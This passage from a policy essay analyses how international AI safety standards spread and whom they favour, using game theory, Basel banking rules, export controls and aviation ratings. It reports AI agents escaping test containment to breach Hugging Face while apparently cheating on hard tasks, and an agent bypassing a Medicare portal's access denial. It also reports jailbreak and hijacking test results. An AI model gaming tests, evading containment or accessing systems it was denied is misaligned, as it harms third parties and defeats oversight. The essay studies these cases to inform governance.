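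The assumption that accidents are independent also becomes less reliable as a method spreads. If all five jurisdictions rely on the same flawed test, they may all release dangerous models at about the same time. Five different tests would probably not share the flaw. A provider that supplies one method to the world therefore needs to pay people to look for weaknesses in that method.

Some evidence suggests that adoption is already a bottleneck. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the second Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt good practices. They don't present research as sufficient, even though their list is mainly a case for more of it.

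### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how a failure at one company can affect people who had no part in it. Both involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to attempts to cheat. The agents had been given difficult test problems, some of them apparently impossible, and looked for the solutions elsewhere. No human had told them to attack anyone.

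Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Two independent research organisations published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI, but Forlini still found gaps in OpenAI's disclosures in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

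Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the July attack is better evidence that harm can spread between companies than that it can spread between countries. The other breach involved a foreign government. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. When Australia's Medicare statistics portal denied it some information, the agent bypassed the restriction and accessed non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

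The damage appears to have been small, but the case fits the second premise well. An American rule that forced OpenAI to contain its agents properly would have protected Australians without any contribution from Australia. But both breaches happened during internal testing, so a rule that applied only to models on sale would have missed them.

The Medicare case also shows why a warning has to come from whoever knows about the danger. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened, in an email to a public mailbox. The Australian government did not know until then. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay but also wanted investigators to find out why his government's systems had missed the intrusion. Better detection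 would have made Australia less dependent on a foreign company's honesty and speed.

Both breaches came from one company, so they aren't evidence that the danger has sources in several countries. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable capabilities soon. But the company has an interest in presenting its failure as a warning about the whole industry, so its prediction needs independent support.

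### What concentration gives and open weights take away

The example with five equal jurisdictions understates what a great power can do, because a few countries carry out most frontier development. Suppose instead that the leading country has a 6% chance of causing a major accident, its rival has a 3% chance, and the other three have a 0.3% chance each. The combined chance is again 9.6%. The leader can reduce it to 3.9% by removing its own risk, which is lower than the 4.9% that would result if all five jurisdictions used the new method.

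Concentration also makes adoption easier. If only the leader and its rival used the method, the combined chance would be 5.3%, so persuading the three smaller jurisdictions would add little. The United States and China could greatly reduce the risk to everyone else by regulating their own companies, but neither could remove the risk from the other. In the example, however much the leader spends at home, most of the remaining 3.9% will still come from its rival.

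Open-weight models weaken this advantage. Their developers publish the weights, so people can run and modify the models in countries that could never have trained them. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. Developers can't take the weights back once they are published, and users can remove most safeguards fairly easily. A careful leading state may therefore control access to a dangerous capability for less than a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

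If open-weight models raised the risk in each of the three smaller jurisdictions from 0.3% to 1.5%, the combined chance would be 7.3% instead of 3.9%, even if the leader caused no accidents. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, and the real effect of the lag is hard to measure. A model can match a competitor's benchmark scores and still be worse at the tasks that matter to an attacker. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them. But a model can be good enough for an attacker without being the best in the world.

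A leading state can still require its own companies to test, before they publish a model's weights, what the model could do if somebody deliberately retrained it to cause harm. It can also require them to remove dangerous material from the training data, a safeguard that Bengio and colleagues consider the hardest to undo later. These measures would protect people wherever the models ended up, but they would not affect weights that companies in other countries publish.

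The months before open-weight models catch up are also useful for defence. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A state with access to the leading models could pay for a search of widely used software and publish repairs before attackers had equally capable tools. Each repair would be a best-shot good and, like an alignment method, would work only where people used it. But a hospital that installs a repair protects its own patients, so it has a much better reason to act than a developer asked to slow down for the whole world's benefit.

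Other defences still have the weakest-link problem. A large state could require its companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, but a customer with bad intentions could then order from a company abroad that doesn't check. Bengio and colleagues therefore want screening to be global, and they argue that coalitions usually deal with AI risks better than single countries do.

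## How safety standards come to favour the states that write them

If every government agreed to screen DNA orders, somebody would still have to decide which orders count as dangerous, what records companies keep and who may inspect them. Each government would probably propose the rules that its own companies already follow. This is consistent with the argument's third premise, that a standard can both benefit the state that writes it and deliver safety.

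*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes one case where any shared standard would have helped and another where the standard favoured domestic manufacturers. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early 1900s, fire companies came from as far away as New York but could do little because their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants. Any common size would have saved buildings, whoever had chosen it. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association, at the request of the country's young ski industry, adopted a design that skis had to follow to earn a safety seal. The official reason was that Japanese snow was different, but no foreign manufacturer's skis met the standard.

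### A game in which both sides want to agree

Suppose states A and B each have their own standard for testing AI models. A common standard would be worth $10 billion to each state, because companies would test each model only once and each government could use the other's results. Switching to the other state's standard costs $4 billion. The table shows each state's gain in billions of dollars, with A's first.

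| | B adopts A's standard | B keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its own | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts B's standard | −4, −4 | 6, 10 |

Both states prefer either common standard to having two, but each would rather the common standard be its own. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Free riding isn't the problem here, because if both states use A's standard, B would lose $6 billion by going back to its own.

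Using different standards can be expensive. NASA lost a $125 million Mars spacecraft in 1999 after a subcontractor that worked in English units forgot to convert some figures to metric (Mattli and Büthe, *Setting International Standards*, 2003).

The safer standard doesn't necessarily win in this game. Suppose B's tests catch more dangerous models, so that using them in both countries is worth $13 billion to each state instead of $10 billion. A would gain $9 billion from adopting them, after paying to switch, but $10 billion from keeping its own standard. If A has the power to decide, both states end up with A's less safe standard, even though together they would gain $22 billion from B's and only $16 billion from A's.

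High switching costs can prevent agreement. If switching cost $12 billion in the original example, B would lose $2 billion by adopting A's standard. A could still persuade B to switch by paying it $3 billion, much as rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs. Otherwise, both standards would remain. Büthe and Mattli give the example of electrical plugs. Some countries' designs are less safe than others, but adopting a common design would mean replacing every socket in many countries, so nobody switches.

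The game fits only the parts of AI safety that are coordination goods, such as a shared format for test reports or a shared definition of an incident. A rule that makes companies hold back dangerous models requires mutual restraint, so the free-rider problem returns. Most safety standards would contain both kinds of provision.

### How power settles the choice

Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) applied this game to radio, telephones and satellites. Many theorists of cooperation at the time asked how states could escape outcomes that were bad for all of them. Krasner thought governments in these fields were mostly arguing about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the example, both common standards are on this frontier when switching costs are $4 billion.

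Krasner described three ways to use power in such an argument. A powerful state can decide who takes part, for instance by writing the standard with its allies and inviting B only to sign. It can move first, passing its standard into law so that B has to choose between $6 billion and nothing. It can also change the payoffs. Suppose again that switching costs $12 billion, and that A threatens to close its market to B's companies, which would cost B $8 billion. B now loses $2 billion by agreeing and $8 billion by refusing, so it agrees, and an observer who saw only the signatures might think both states had gained.

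Powerful states don't always want a standard. Countries with observation satellites could photograph other countries without asking them, and no common rules emerged. Radio was different, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even the strongest state needed other states to cooperate. Governments agreed on rules for radio and changed them as the balance of power shifted. Much of AI testing is closer to satellite photography, because the United States can examine its own companies' models, and any foreign model whose weights are public, without other countries' agreement.

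Power is only part of the explanation. Mattli and Büthe accept the game but argue that whether a country's firms move first or second depends largely on how well its domestic institutions fit the international ones. That fit is mostly an accident of history. About 80% of international product standards come from two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their committees settle the scope of a standard at the start and don't normally reopen it. They accept objections only on technical grounds and expect each country to present a single position. A company that hears about a proposal late has therefore lost much of its chance to influence the standard.

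European countries usually have a single national standards body, which passes on news from the international standards bodies in Geneva and works out a national position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which often reserve this news for paying members. Büthe and Mattli surveyed 1,385 standards managers and experts in five industries in 2001 and 2002. They found that 93% of the Europeans thought standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52% of the Americans. American firms were also more likely than European ones to find that the first draft of an international standard differed from their existing practices. Power alone does not easily explain this difference, since the United States and Europe were about equally powerful in these negotiations.

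The survey is old, covered no software companies and relied on managers' accounts of their own experience. If its lesson carries over to AI, American companies could build most of the world's leading models and still lose arguments about how to test them. China, like each European country, has a single national standards body, which might give it an advantage, but the survey did not include Chinese firms.

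### Drezner's four outcomes

The political scientist Daniel Drezner predicts what happens to international standards from two conflicts of interest, one among the great powers and one between them and everybody else. He defines a great power as a government with a very large market. In 2007 that meant the United States and the European Union, and he now counts China as well. The table is based on the Internet Governance Project's summary of his theory (2007).

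| | Other states mostly go along or line up behind a great power | Other states resist or want many different things |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards: nearly everyone follows one set | Club standards: the great powers write the rules in a small forum and press others to follow |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: each leads its own group | Sham standards: governments sign principles that nobody enforces |

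Drezner gave examples in a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound. The United States and the European Union agreed on how to run the technical side of the internet and let private bodies manage it. After the financial crises of the 1990s, both wanted stricter financial rules, which would be costly for banks in developing countries, so they wrote the rules in a club called the Financial Stability Forum. They disagreed about genetically modified crops, and other countries split between the American and the European rules. Drezner's example of a sham standard is the right to free expression in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

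Whether the great powers agree depends largely on how hard it would be to change their existing rules. Drezner expects agreement to be hardest in mature industries whose owners and workers can't easily move to another business, because they fight hardest against change. Advanced AI is a young industry, and few companies have spent decades adapting to one country's tests. That should make agreement easier now than later. But some AI rules affect political speech, which governments disagreed about long before AI existed.

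Drezner's theory predicts whether states will follow a standard, not whether the standard will make anyone safer. Two great powers could adopt the same useless test, and a club of states could impose a good one on countries that had no say in it.

### The Basel capital accord

The 1988 Basel accord on bank capital is a good test of the premise because powerful states wrote this safety standard partly to benefit their own companies. A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. If a regulator demands capital equal to 8% of loans, a bank with $8 billion of capital can lend $100 billion. At 4%, the bank can lend $200 billion, so it earns more in good years but fails sooner in bad ones.

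During the Latin American debt crisis, Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund more money but wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that this would disadvantage them against foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which faced looser rules and were winning over a third of international lending. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress then tied the higher requirements to an international agreement. American and British regulators agreed on a common position in 1987 and used access to their financial markets to press Japan to accept it. The Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, agreed on the standard late that year, and more than 100 countries later adopted it.

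The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. According to another Cato Institute publication, the accord's two stated aims were to make the banking system sounder and to make competition between international banks less unequal.

On one reading, the accord solved a shared problem. Each regulator wanted safer banks but feared that a stricter rule at home would send business abroad, and a common minimum removed that fear. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that American politicians were trying to escape a dilemma at home, where taxpayers wanted safer banks and bankers didn't want to pay for them. An international standard compensated American banks for the new rule by shifting income to them from Japanese banks. They point out that agreement came only after the United States used its financial power to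 remove the option of carrying on as before.

In the game, Japan on the first reading is the state that gains $6 billion but would have preferred $10 billion. On the second, it is the state that accepts a $2 billion loss because refusing would cost it $8 billion. The sequence of events favours the second reading as an explanation of why the United States acted, but it doesn't show that the standard failed to make banks safer. Congress wanted safer banks before it wanted help against Japanese ones, and a rule that makes a competitor hold more capital also makes it less likely to collapse.

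A Basel Committee working group found in 1999 that average capital at major banks in the Group of Ten had risen from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though it couldn't be sure the accord was the cause. Critics, including the Cato Institute, doubt that the accord achieved either of its aims.

The accord was least safe where the states that wrote it had favoured themselves or made concessions to win a rival's consent. A bank needed no capital for a dollar loan to the government of Turkey, which belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A dollar loan to the government of Singapore, which did not belong, required the full 8%. This difference had little to do with which government was more likely to repay. Japan also won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. When the Tokyo stock market collapsed in 1990,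 much of that capital disappeared just as the banks began to need it.

### Which choices in an AI standard shift advantage

One such detail in an AI standard is the rule for deciding which models it covers. A compute threshold, such as the one in the EU AI Act, covers models trained with more than a set number of calculations. It is easy to check before a model exists, but it most affects the companies with the most chips, which are largely American. A Chinese company that reached the same capability with a third of the calculations could stay below the threshold. It might also train its model on the outputs of an American one, a method called distillation. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover both the Chinese and the American model, but somebody has to build and test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

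The treatment of open weights matters even more to the balance between the two countries. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes how Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. A standard requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous would be a sensible safety rule, but no developer of open-weight models could comply with it. Exempting those models would help Chinese companies but would not reduce the danger. Because the rule would serve both safety and American commercial interests, Chinese officials would find it hard to tell which motivated an American proposal.

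Required tests favour the companies that helped design them. A company whose engineers already run a test knows how to pass it and doesn't have to pay for new staff or software. The state that writes a standard also chooses which failures count. It can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, which protects people everywhere, or whether the model's account of history matches a government's, which does nothing for their safety.

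Safety audits can expose a company's secrets. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of an employee while a model is being trained. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no Chinese rule gives an outside evaluator this kind of continuing role. Access during training would reveal dangers that a test of the finished product might miss, but it would also show the evaluator how the company builds its models. If only American organisations could qualify as evaluators, a Chinese company would have to choose between revealing its methods to a rival country and failing the audit. American companies would object just as strongly to Chinese evaluators.

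Finally, much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a set of tests costs $20 million per model, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it on testing one model a year, while a company with revenue of $200 million spends 10%. The standard then protects large companies from smaller competitors, at home as well as abroad. Exempting small companies solves this, but if one of them builds a very capable model, it could go untested. A government could instead pay for the tests itself, and one with a large enough stake in safety should be willing to.

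Each of these choices is partly about safety and partly about advantage. A practical way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a government would keep the provision if it fell hardest on its own companies.

### The American centre and the White House accord

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its instructions. The department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess foreign models, guard against burdensome regulation of American technology abroad and help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

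The American government argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies without making anyone safer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The administration also believes that an American lead in AI protects against hostile uses of the technology. On that view, any standard that helps American companies promotes safety, which makes the claim that it does so almost impossible to refute. The claim would be more convincing if officials could name an American advantage they had given up because it was dangerous.

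The centre's tests of American models reduce risk more clearly than the rest of its work. In 2025 it found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, which benefited users in every country without harming any foreign company. But the testing agreements are voluntary, so a company can decline a test or release a model before the centre has finished testing it.

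Its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, combined safety tests with a product comparison. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These findings are useful to anyone choosing a model, including people in China, and DeepSeek could use them to improve its products. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, other researchers can repeat the tests.

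The evaluation also compared prices and measured how often the models repeated what it called misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Neither measure has much to do with accidents, misuse or loss of control. Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion that would apply even to a perfectly safe foreign model. The hijacking results could still be correct, but his statement gave Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss them. Those results cover models from 2025, so they don't show how secure Chinese models are now.

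On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

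The accord has little in common with the ski standard. It puts no burden on foreign companies and, because most of the leading models come from its six signatories, careful work by them would protect people abroad. An external auditor could have made a difference to the breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare if allowed to see internal tests. But the companies can stop complying whenever it becomes expensive. If Congress treated the accord as a reason not to legislate, the companies would gain more from it than the public would. The accord is much weaker evidence that the United States will pay for safety than a law that cost the six companies money would be.

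### China's framework and its binding rules

China's best-known AI safety document is also voluntary. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the third version on 14 September 2026. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote this version with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI systems show signs of improving themselves at an accelerating rate, and that their development might escape human prediction and control. It also covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. American researchers worry about much the same dangers. Yet TC260's principles describe promoting innovation as the first priority, and preventing risk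 as the starting point and the goal.

The most practical part is an appendix on AI agents. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the appendix calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A human should approve high-risk actions, and the operator should cancel an agent's credentials when it is retired. Limits on permissions and a human check might have stopped the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. These measures would work equally well for an American company and do not obviously favour a Chinese one.

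Other provisions have less to do with safety as most people understand it. OhmyNews reports that the framework lists the loss of supplies through other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI, and includes respect for national sovereignty among the principles of trustworthy AI. A chip shortage may seriously harm Chinese companies, but it doesn't make a model more likely to help a terrorist or escape from a test. Calling the shortage a safety risk gives officials a safety argument for buying Chinese chips. The framework also covers threats to the state's ideology, which the government would want to control whether or not AI was dangerous.

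China's binding rules are separate from the framework. The main ones apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. According to Zhao, some services require security assessments and filings before launch, and companies must afterwards control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. Complying with these rules costs Chinese companies money, so the rules are better evidence of a willingness to pay than the American accord. But some of that money goes towards censorship, such as removing political answers from chatbots, rather than preventing accidents. The leading American companies don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, partly by their own choice, so it is hard to tell how much the rules protect domestic firms from them.

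China's rules are weakest for open-weight models, where Chinese companies compete most successfully abroad. Zhao notes that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A Chinese developer could then face an inspection before offering a chatbot in Shanghai but not before releasing the same model's weights worldwide. The government may have written the rules with domestic chatbots in mind, but the gap still leaves foreigners with less protection than Chinese users and spares the country's open-weight developers an expensive duty. The rules would also not cover accidents during internal testing.

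China says it opposes letting any one state write the rules. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to take the main role. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that AI risks cross borders too easily for national rules to contain them, and that export controls and technological blockades leave less room for cooperation. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the telecoms company ZTE.

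The point about borders is a good one, and it applies whether China or the United States is supplying safety out of self-interest. But choosing the forum is also one of Krasner's uses of power. A standard written in the United Nations, where China has many partners and American companies have no vote, is likely to differ from one that Washington drafts with its allies. China's proposal for a world AI organisation raises the same issue, because a state can sincerely want every country to have a say and also expect to benefit when they do.

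### Where the two sides' standards could meet

Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ over how to frame and rank them. In Drezner's terms, different parts of AI safety may therefore have different outcomes. Rules about political content are likely to remain rival standards at best, since neither government could accept the other's. A broad declaration that AI should be safe and controllable would be simple to sign but could easily become a sham standard. Standards for containing AI agents are more promising, because both governments have seen what can happen when containment fails and neither has much to lose from the other's precautions.

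Countries are already competing over whose standard to use. China has started to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse expects to be the first in the world. If Chinese experts finish it early and take it to the ISO or the IEC, they could shape the scope of an international standard before American companies agree on a position. World Trade Organization rules oblige members to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible, so the winning draft could influence regulations in many countries.

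American companies would then have to pay to switch, as Japanese banks did after Basel. The effect on safety would depend on what the draft requires. Permission limits, emergency stops and human approval work the same way whoever proposes them. A requirement to use a Chinese identity system for agents, or to store their activity records where Chinese officials could read them, would be much harder to defend as a safety measure. An American requirement to route the same records through Washington would be just as hard to defend.

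## How a great power gets others to follow its standard

An international standard for AI agents would bind nobody until a government wrote it into law. The fourth premise of the argument is that a great power can get foreign governments and companies to follow its standard. It could make compliance a condition for selling in its market or buying its chips. It could also inspect foreign regulators and restrict trade with countries whose regulators fail, or offer something valuable in return for compliance.

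In the five-jurisdiction example, using the new safety method would leave the fifth jurisdiction a little over $1 billion a year worse off, so a threat or an offer worth slightly more than that would change its decision. A great power that would bear a quarter of the loss from an accident would gain about $4.8 billion a year if the fifth jurisdiction adopted the method, so it could spend a lot on persuasion and still come out ahead.

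The threat or offer works only if it depends on what the other state does. Suppose that access to American chips is worth $5 billion a year to the fifth jurisdiction. If p₁ is its chance of getting the chips when it uses the safety method, and p₀ is its chance when it doesn't, its incentive to use the method is

(p₁ − p₀) × $5 billion

This is enough only if using the method raises the chance of getting chips by at least about 21 percentage points. A close ally might have a 90% chance without the method and a 100% chance with it, which makes the incentive $0.5 billion. A rival whose chance rises from 0% to 10% has the same incentive. Both will refuse to use the method, the ally because it expects to get the chips anyway and the rival because it expects to be denied them even if it uses the method.

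This suggests testing any measure that a government defends as AI safety enforcement by asking whether a state that meets the safety condition gains access. If access depends on political alignment instead, the measure may protect a technological lead, but it gives other countries no reason to be careful.

### Access to a large market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules to the rest of the world without a treaty. Companies that sell in the EU have to follow its rules there, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply.

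The best-known example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe its influence on company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted European privacy policy to keep access to the European market.

Whether an AI safety rule spreads in this way depends on how easily a company can confine it to Europe. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year in profit in Europe, which then requires extra safety work. The work costs $100 million a year, and the resulting delays cost another $50 million in European sales. The company will stay in Europe, because leaving would lose it far more than that. But following the rule in the rest of the world would cost it a further $250 million in delayed sales. It will therefore sell the safer product only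 in Europe if running a separate European version costs less than $250 million, and everywhere if it costs more.

A company can easily confine some safeguards to one market, for example by turning on an extra filter only for European accounts. But if it removes dangerous biology from a model's training data to satisfy European regulators, it would have to train a second model to include that material for customers elsewhere. Security against the theft of model weights cannot be limited to Europe either. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for training, testing and security, and weakest for filters that a company adds after training.

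The EU AI Act covers several of the measures that are hard to confine. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, on the European market. The company must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, though the requirements are lighter for some open-weight models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including with simulated attacks.

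These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. A company with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion. If compliance cost $400 million, the fine alone would deter the company only if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than about one in four. Losing the European market would cost it $3 billion a year, twice as much as the fine.

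The Act passes the test because a Chinese developer that meets its requirements can sell in Europe on the same terms as a French one, regardless of relations between China and the EU. It also shows that a regulatory power can set conditions for models that its own companies couldn't build.

But Europe's position is weaker than the size of its market suggests. Excluding a model with no close substitute hurts European businesses as well as the developer, and it hurts them more as foreign companies' technological lead grows. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe has little to lose from exclusion, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from it. It is also unclear how far the Act covers systems that a company uses only internally, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

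Two months of enforcement are too few to show whether the Act changes what companies do outside Europe. So far there is little sign that other governments are copying its design. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the jurisdictions it studied, including the EU, regulate the same four functions in similar terms. This is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because the similarities could also come from the international documents that all the jurisdictions draw on. And of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold.

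### Control of scarce inputs

A state that controls something AI developers need can set conditions for supplying it. Trager and colleagues identify algorithms, data and computing power as the three essential inputs. Computing power may be the easiest to control because a chip, unlike an algorithm, is unavailable to others while one developer is using it.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands have added their own controls, which help block exports of chipmaking machines (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*). These controls don't give China a reason to adopt a safety standard, because no safety law it could pass would end them. They might still make the world safer if American developers used the extra time to be more careful, but they give Chinese developers no reason to do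 the same.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that came closer to passing. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world and imposed the first American export controls on model weights, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe. It also set security requirements for storing the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

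The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused chips. Most of the world faced a cap on how many chips each country could import. A company in one of these countries could get more if its data centres met the security requirements.

For the middle group, the rule passed the test. A Brazilian company that secured its data centres would have received more chips, and the world would have gained some protection against the theft of model weights. The condition covered only this part of AI safety, since the company didn't have to show that it tested its models or contained its agents. For the other two groups, political alignment mattered more than security. A Chinese data centre with excellent security would still have been refused chips, and close allies could already buy most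 of what they wanted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says its exceptions were for destinations that raised no national security or foreign policy concerns.

The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have held back American innovation, and officials said it would have damaged relations with other countries. The Bureau also told companies, in new guidance, to check more carefully that their technology wasn't reaching American adversaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, withdrawing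 the rule also made it easier to work with countries it would have restricted. Those countries got better access without having to secure anything in return.

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that limited quantities and required checks on who would use the chips. Buyers did not have to show that they had tested their models for dangerous abilities, so making safer AI did not help Chinese companies gain access. Supporters of the sales argue that they preserve America's lead by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

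These reversals weaken any future offer. Securing a data centre takes money and time, and a company won't spend either if it expects the next president to change the rule. The relevant p₁ in the formula is its value when the chips arrive, and nobody can be sure what that will be.

Smuggling also weakens the incentive by raising p₀, the chance of getting chips without meeting the condition. Little is known about the trade, but the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Smuggled chips are more expensive and come without the manufacturer's support, so the controls still have some effect, but they haven't stopped Chinese companies from releasing some of the world's best open-weight models. It is hard to say how much better those models would be without the controls.

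### Ratings for foreign aviation regulators

The United States has made access depend on safety much more consistently in aviation. Before the Department of Transportation lets a foreign airline fly to the United States, it asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to evaluate the airline's home regulator. The FAA usually sends a team to the regulator's country. It then rates the regulator against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states.

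The FAA rates regulators rather than airlines because an international treaty, the Chicago Convention, makes each country responsible for overseeing its own airlines. The FAA may not evaluate a foreign airline inside the airline's own country, according to *international travel*, an archived web page about the programme. Foreign governments can inspect an airline's documents and the physical condition of its aircraft, but not much else.

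The FAA gives a country one of two ratings. Airlines from a Category 1 country can add flights to the United States and sell seats under an American airline's flight numbers. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights but can't start new ones. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a Category 2 rating means that a country's laws fall short of the international minimum or that its regulator lacks something essential, such as trained staff or adequate inspection procedures. Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996 when the FAA reassessed it in October 2018 and moved it to Category 2.

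The FAA has given passing safety ratings to an American rival and failing ones to an ally, so both had a reason to meet the standard. In April 2025, its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed China in Category 1, the passing grade, and Bangladesh in Category 2. Israel, one of America's closest partners, had also spent time in Category 2. International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel's aviation safety rating to Category 1* reported that Israeli airlines couldn't add American services until the FAA raised the rating.

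The standard's origin may also help, because countries that fail an FAA assessment have broken rules they agreed to as members of ICAO. Punishing them should therefore cause less of the resentment that Reuben and Riedl observed when the main beneficiary of a public good punished the others. Failing countries can also get help. Trager and colleagues describe how experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained aviation officials in Kyrgyzstan after a critical ICAO audit in 2016.

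Other large markets use the same standards. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum, and the EU has a similar rule. A country with poor oversight therefore risks losing several markets at once, though no single government had to organise this.

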